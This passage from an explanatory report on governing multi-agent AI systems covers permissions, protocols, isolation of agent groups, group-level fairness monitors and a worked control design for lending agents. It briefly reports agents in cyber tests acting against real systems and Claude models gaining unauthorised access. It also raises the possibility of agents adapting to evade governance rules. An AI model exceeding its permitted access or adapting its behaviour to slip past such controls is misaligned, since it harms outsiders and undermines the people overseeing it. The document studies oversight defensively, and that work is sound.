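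Which options a restriction removes matters more than how many. Cutting an agent's choices from 1,000 to 100 reduces its variety by only a third, from 10 bits to 6.6. An agent that can read bank accounts but not make payments may have lost only one option, but it can no longer send the money to a thief. Permissions can still combine to allow harm, as with the two bank agents that could together leak merger papers to the trading desk.

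AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a real case of limiting agents' permissions. The institute had given agents internet access in a cybersecurity test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. It resumed most of its testing about eight weeks after reporting the incident. The tighter controls protect outsiders, but they may make the tests less like a real attack.

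If permissions are too tight, staff may turn to agents that their employer does not know about. Telukunta and colleagues mention these "shadow agents" as a known pattern in companies. An employer that measured only its approved agents might see fewer violations while the total rose.

### Protocols and separation

A *protocol* is a set of rules for how agents exchange messages. By the earlier estimate, an unrestricted 100-word message has a variety of 1,000 bits. Suppose a payment protocol allows only an amount (10,000 possible values), a payee (one million) and a purpose (100). Each message then has a variety of about 40 bits. A monitor can check every field, and agents have less room to misunderstand or manipulate one another.

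But an agent can't use such a form to explain that a flood has delayed a customer's payment. A free-text box would allow this but bring back most of the variety that the form removed. A shared protocol can also spread a *worm*, a hostile message that makes each agent pass it on. And whoever designs the protocol may serve their own interests. Chan and colleagues give the example of a business that earns its money from advertising and prefers a protocol that makes advertisements hard to block.

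Agents have some reason to stay within a popular protocol, since an agent that leaves it can no longer deal with everyone who uses it. This gives protocols an advantage over permissions, because an operator may gain by avoiding permissions.

Separating agents limits how far a failure can spread. A system of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs, but only 495,000 if the agents are divided into 100 isolated groups of 100. A worm that starts in one group can reach at most 100 agents. Separation does not prevent failures within a group, or failures caused by a fault in a model that all the groups use.

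Isolation also prevents useful trade between groups. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a fully sealed market of agents would be useless, because its results have to reach people at some point. They suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But if each of the 100 agents in an infected group has even a 1% chance of infecting a new group, each group infects one other on average. Above that rate, a worm can spread through much of the population despite the barriers.

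No single company controls how well separated a market is. Each company may gain by connecting its agents to one more partner, while the risk of contagion falls on everyone. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat separation as a collective action problem and expect a highly connected agent economy to emerge by default.

Barriers can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because a test environment run by another company had a wrong setting.

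Agents on private computers are the hardest to cover, because no company stands between them and the outside world to monitor them. One remedy is to regulate the services whose cooperation they need. Banks and shops could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, and Tomašev and colleagues note that a law could even ban such transactions. A service could also attract agents to a separate, monitored channel by letting them work faster there than through its ordinary website. Neither method stops an agent that breaks into a computer, since it doesn't need the owner's cooperation.

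*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that the infrastructure for agents is less mature for detecting and remedying harm. Chan and colleagues discuss *rollbacks*, which reverse an agent's actions as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. They warn that easy reversal could make developers and users less careful, and suggest charging for it through insurance.

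### When every agent passes and the group fails

A group of agents can do harm even when the controls on each agent work as intended. Telukunta and colleagues examined 22 software tools for managing agents and found that none fully covered behaviour that emerges in groups.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show how this could happen in lending. Some applicants have *thin files*, meaning few credit records, so estimates of their creditworthiness are less certain. Each agent subtracts a penalty for this uncertainty:

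score = estimate − λ × s,

where s is the uncertainty and λ is the agent's caution. In the paper's simulation, s is 0.65 for thin files and 0.30 for others, and λ starts at about 0.3. Two applicants with the same estimate of 0.7 would then score 0.505 and 0.61. With a pass mark of 0.55, the agent would decline the applicant with the thin file and approve the other.

The check on each agent tests whether applicants with the same score get the same decision. Every agent always passes, because the unequal treatment happens earlier, when the agent calculates the score.

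The researchers simulated 200 such agents for 400 steps and repeated the run 20 times. The two groups of applicants were equally creditworthy, but the agents became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. Under the collective rule, the groups' approval rates should differ by no more than 5 percentage points.

| | Local checks only | Local checks and group-level control |
|---|---|---|
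| Violations of the local check | None | None |
| Final gap in approval rates | 41 points | 5.2 points |

The group-level control measured the gap directly. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the control reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction proportional to the excess. Local checks could not have triggered this response because they did not measure the gap and so never registered an error.

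The simulation shows that the failure is possible, but not that it is common or that real banks could correct it as well as the simulated control did. That control had perfect, immediate access to the gap, and the researchers did not count what the corrections would cost the bank. The agents were also simple formulas. Language models might learn the rule and change their behaviour to avoid its effects, so a fair test of governance would need to compare populations with and without the rule after they have had time to adapt.

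A second simulation tested a monitor that looks for any change in the pattern of decisions. It compares the observed distribution P with an expected distribution Q through the statistic

M₂ = 1 − [H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2],

with entropy in bits. M₂ is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. In half of 200 runs, the agents' behaviour drifted, first among harmless actions and later towards a prohibited one. The M₂ monitor gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, against 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Much of this advantage came from the design of the simulation, in which harmless changes always preceded the harmful ones by 70 steps.

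M₂ also depends on which categories people choose. Suppose a bank receives equal numbers of applications from people with thin and thick files and approves 60% of each. If the approval rate falls to 40% for thin files and rises to 80% for thick ones, the overall rate is still 60%. A monitor that counted only approvals and refusals would still show an M₂ of exactly 1.

### A worked design for one essential variable

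Suppose a bank uses 200 agents to decide 4,000 loan applications a day, half of them from people with thin credit files. The essential variable is the gap in approval rates between these applicants and the rest. The board defines the acceptable set as gaps of 5 percentage points or less, as in the simulation, although that figure is not a legal standard.

The sensor is an ordinary program that counts approvals over the past seven days in a loan ledger the agents cannot edit. That period covers 14,000 applications from each group. If about 60% are approved, chance will move the measured gap by no more than 1.2 points in 95% of weeks.

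The automatic response begins at 3 points because the true gap may already be larger than the reading. The reading could be 1.2 points too low by chance. In the simulation, the gap grew by an average of 0.09 points a step, so if a step is a day, a seven-day average lags the true gap by about 0.3 points. At a reading of 3, the true gap is therefore unlikely to be above 4.5 points, and at that average rate it would take five or six days to grow from 4.5 to 5.

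| Measured gap | Automatic response | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 points | None | Test the sensor and practise reviewing cases |
| 3 to 5 points | Restore the last approved value of λ in every agent, and send thin-file refusals by the 20 agents with the largest gaps to reviewers | Decide those cases and look for the cause |
| Above 5 points | Send all thin-file applications to the simpler formula that the bank used before it had agents | Decide when the agents may resume |

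The 20 agents might refuse about 100 thin-file applicants a day. Two or three people could check these refusals at ten minutes each. But if a shared signal has made all 200 agents equally cautious, correcting the decisions of 20 removes only a tenth of the gap, whereas restoring λ affects every agent at once. The bank also has to keep the old formula in working order as a fallback in case λ is not the cause.

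Each week, staff submit pairs of invented applicants who differ only in how many credit records they have, and check that the ledger and the sensor record the decisions correctly. Twice a year they switch to the old formula as a drill. Only people can change the limit or give agents back their authority.

People also have to find out whether the gap reflects a real difference in risk. They can't tell from the ledger, because nobody knows whether a declined applicant would have repaid. The bank could make small loans to a random sample of people whom the agents narrowly declined. With 100 of these loans a week in each group, it could detect a difference of one or two percentage points in default rates after about a year.

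Some harm will still occur. If an update to the agents' shared model raised the gap from 2 points to 20 overnight, the seven-day reading would be 4.6 after one day and 7.1 after two. If restoring λ did not help, the agents would wrongly decline about 720 people before the old formula took over. The bank could reopen their applications, but some people would already have lost the purchase they needed the loan for.

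Agents could also keep approval rates equal by offering thin-file applicants much smaller loans, so the bank should measure loan amounts too. If thin-file applicants stopped applying because they heard that the bank usually refused them, the bank might see this in a fall in their applications, but not in the approval gap. The bank also cannot measure the gap for every possible group, because twenty yes-or-no traits can combine in more than a million ways and it receives only 28,000 applications a week. Complaints may be the first evidence of a gap the bank has not thought to measure, so its reviewers should spend some of their time reading them.
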